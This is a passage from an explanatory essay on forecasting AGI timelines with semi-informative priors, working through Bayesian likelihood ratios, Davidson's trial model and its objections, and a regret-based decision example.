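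The prior doesn't help much in comparing these forecasts, because it barely distinguishes one definition of AGI from another. Epoch AI lists this among the prior's weaknesses. Changing the definition changes the result only if the forecaster also changes the first-trial probability or the weight given to AGI being impossible, and nobody can estimate either precisely enough to separate Legg's Minimal AGI from Hassabis's AGI.

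How far we move towards the researchers' forecasts depends on how much we trust them. Legg and Hassabis know about systems that their company hasn't released, which is a good reason to listen to them. But their company benefits when people expect AGI soon, and the founders of the field were far too optimistic in 1956.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The rule says

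new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if AGI will arrive by 2030, divided by its probability if AGI will not. Here is the calculation for someone who moves from 3% to 50%.

1. A chance of 3% is odds of 3/97, or 0.031.
2. A chance of 50% is odds of 1.
3. The likelihood ratio must therefore be 97/3, or about 32.

So the evidence has to be 32 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. For instance, someone might think that AI as good as today's had an 80% chance of existing by now if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 2.5% chance if it isn't.

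The starting point makes a big difference to the result.

| Starting chance | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Chance after evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9% |
| 3% | 32 | 24% |
| 8% | 11.5 | 47% |

The prior matters even to someone with a lot of evidence. Two people who agree completely about what current AI shows can still reach probabilities of 9% and 24% because one bases the prior on years and the other on research effort.

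A ratio of 32 is large but not absurd. The prior spreads most of its probability over very long waits, and if AGI were a century away, we would expect AI in 2026 to be much worse than it is. In 2021 Davidson cited scientific research as an example of something AI systems were not close to doing as well as people. Within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for 167 years, and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). A 16-year-old produced some of the month's other results by running her own AI system from a laptop.

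It is harder to say how much this supports AGI by 2030 in particular, since the same results would be unsurprising if AGI were coming in 2035. We can split the effort-based forecast into three periods: 2.7% for AGI by 2030, 5.4% for 2031 to 2040, and 91.9% for later or never. Suppose, for illustration, that AI as good as today's had an 80% chance of existing by now if AGI arrives by 2030, and a 50% chance if AGI arrives between 2031 and 2040. The table shows the results for different values of that chance if AGI arrives after 2040 or never.

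| Chance of AI this good by now if AGI comes after 2040 or never | Updated chance of AGI by 2030 | Updated chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 21% |
| 5% | 23% | 51% |
| 1% | 37% | 84% |
| 0% | 44% | 100% |

The updated forecast for 2040 depends mostly on how likely it is that systems like today's would exist at least fourteen years before AGI. On these assumptions, anyone who puts that chance at 5% or less should think AGI by 2040 is at least as likely as not. But even someone who rules out AGI arriving after 2040 gets only a 44% chance of AGI by 2030. A forecast as confident as Hassabis's therefore also needs evidence that AGI is a few years away rather than ten, such as a measured trend in how quickly AI is gaining the abilities it still lacks.

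Mathematical results are weaker evidence about those abilities than they might seem, because a computer can check a proof but there is no comparable check for whether someone is running a company or raising a child well, two more of Davidson's 2021 examples. VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the AI systems' output.

It's also easy to count the same evidence several times. Three independent proofs, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would have a combined ratio of 64 and raise a probability of 3% to 66%. But if all three came from the same underlying ability, the second and third would add little, and the result would be closer to the 11% from one proof alone. Legg and Hassabis have seen the same results as everyone else, so a forecaster who has already updated on those results should update less on their opinions.

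### Ruling out the next few years

Evidence about current AI can lower the forecast too. In 2021 Davidson suggested that anyone who thought AI was then too far from AGI to get there within five years could pretend it was already the end of 2025 and count the years up to then as failures. This lowered his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years did pass without AGI, so his 2021 mixture also implies a 4.6% chance for the years from 2026 to 2036, if its assumptions about growth still hold.

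Someone who is sure today that AGI won't arrive before the end of 2028 can apply the same correction to the main forecast. The chance by the end of 2030 then falls from 2.7% to 1.3%, while the chance by the end of 2040 falls only from 8.1% to 6.7%. This correction was easier to justify in 2021 than it is now, because ruling out the next two years today means being certain that Legg's full AGI won't come early and that Hassabis's lower figure is wrong.

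### Objections to the trial model

Inventions don't usually have the same chance of success at every attempt. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making an electric light bulb. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy made a wire glow, and inventors patented light bulbs about forty years before Edison did. The chance of success was close to zero for most of history and then rose to near certainty within a few decades, once people had the necessary materials and knew enough about electricity.

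Edison's search for a filament gives the trial model some support, because he tested thousands of plant fibres and each had some small chance of working. But that search took up only a short period at the end of a long history, while the prior applies the model to the whole history of AI.

A better defence is that the prior doesn't need trials at all. Suppose there is a threshold, an amount of cumulative effort at which AGI becomes possible and arrives at once. The forecaster doesn't know where it is, and gives a probability of K/(K + x) to its being more than x doublings after 1956. If the first D doublings have not reached it, the chance that it lies within the next d is

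1 − (K + D)/(K + D + d) = d/(K + D + d)

This is the same formula as before, so a sharp threshold at an unknown level of effort gives the same forecast as a long series of equally promising trials. Davidson makes the same general point, that we can treat the prior as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI needs instead of thinking in terms of trials.

The shape of that distribution could be wrong. Davidson tried two alternatives with a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year. If failures never lower the yearly chance, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.2%. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in every year from 1956 onwards, it rises to 5.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it rises from 8.9% to 15% and 16% respectively. He suspects that no reasonable alternative would change the forecast by more than a factor of two, unless it treated the coming years as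 special. An isolated forecaster has no grounds for doing that, but someone who can see that the materials for a light bulb have just become available does. The objection is therefore a better reason to update on current evidence than to choose a different prior.

Another objection is that nobody can say what the "first trial" was, or what chance of success it had. We can avoid the term by starting from the equivalent 25% chance of success in a field's first hundred years, which is easier to compare with the history of other fields.

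We can also leave out 1956. Davidson points out that someone who began with a chance of 1/10 and saw ten failures would now make the same forecast as someone who began with 1/20 and saw none. The forecast depends only on the sum of K and D, which is now about 28.7 doublings. The main forecast therefore gives an even chance that AGI will need at least another 28.7 doublings, which would multiply all the AI research ever done by over 400 million.

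Stating it like this helps because, as *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) argues, an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear at the start instead of scattering them. It also makes the prior easier to doubt. Few people who have used current AI systems would guess that AGI needs 400 million times as much research as has been done so far. Much of that doubt comes from evidence that the prior deliberately leaves out, but some may come from a feeling that such a long wait was never plausible, which again favours a prior with an end point.

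The prior also does not account for the fact that fast hiring can be a sign of progress. Davidson acknowledges that every method he tried for counting researchers has this drawback. Suppose two fields have done the same amount of research and are hiring equally fast, one because of a run of breakthroughs and the other because a government is paying for jobs. The prior gives both fields the same forecast, but the first should get a higher one.

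We could correct for this with a likelihood ratio above 1 for the growth itself. The ratio should be modest, since AI research also grew quickly in the 1980s, when it was still decades from AGI. It should be even smaller for anyone who has already updated on the breakthroughs that attracted the new researchers.

Another worry is that a single probability hides how unsure the forecaster is. An academic who reviewed the Open Philanthropy report compared a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. We would give both a 50% chance of heads, but we know much more about the first. The reviewer would keep the separate priors and their weights instead of averaging them, and choose the action that avoids the most serious regret.

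Averaging the priors can lead to a different decision from limiting the worst regret. Suppose there are five equally weighted priors, one implying that AGI is near and four implying that it is far away. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Preparing is worth 3/5 on average, so someone who uses the average should not prepare. But someone who wants to limit their worst regret should prepare, because preparing can turn out at most 1 worse than not preparing, while not preparing can turn out 2 worse than preparing. A forecast of a few per cent is therefore not enough by itself to justify ignoring AGI.
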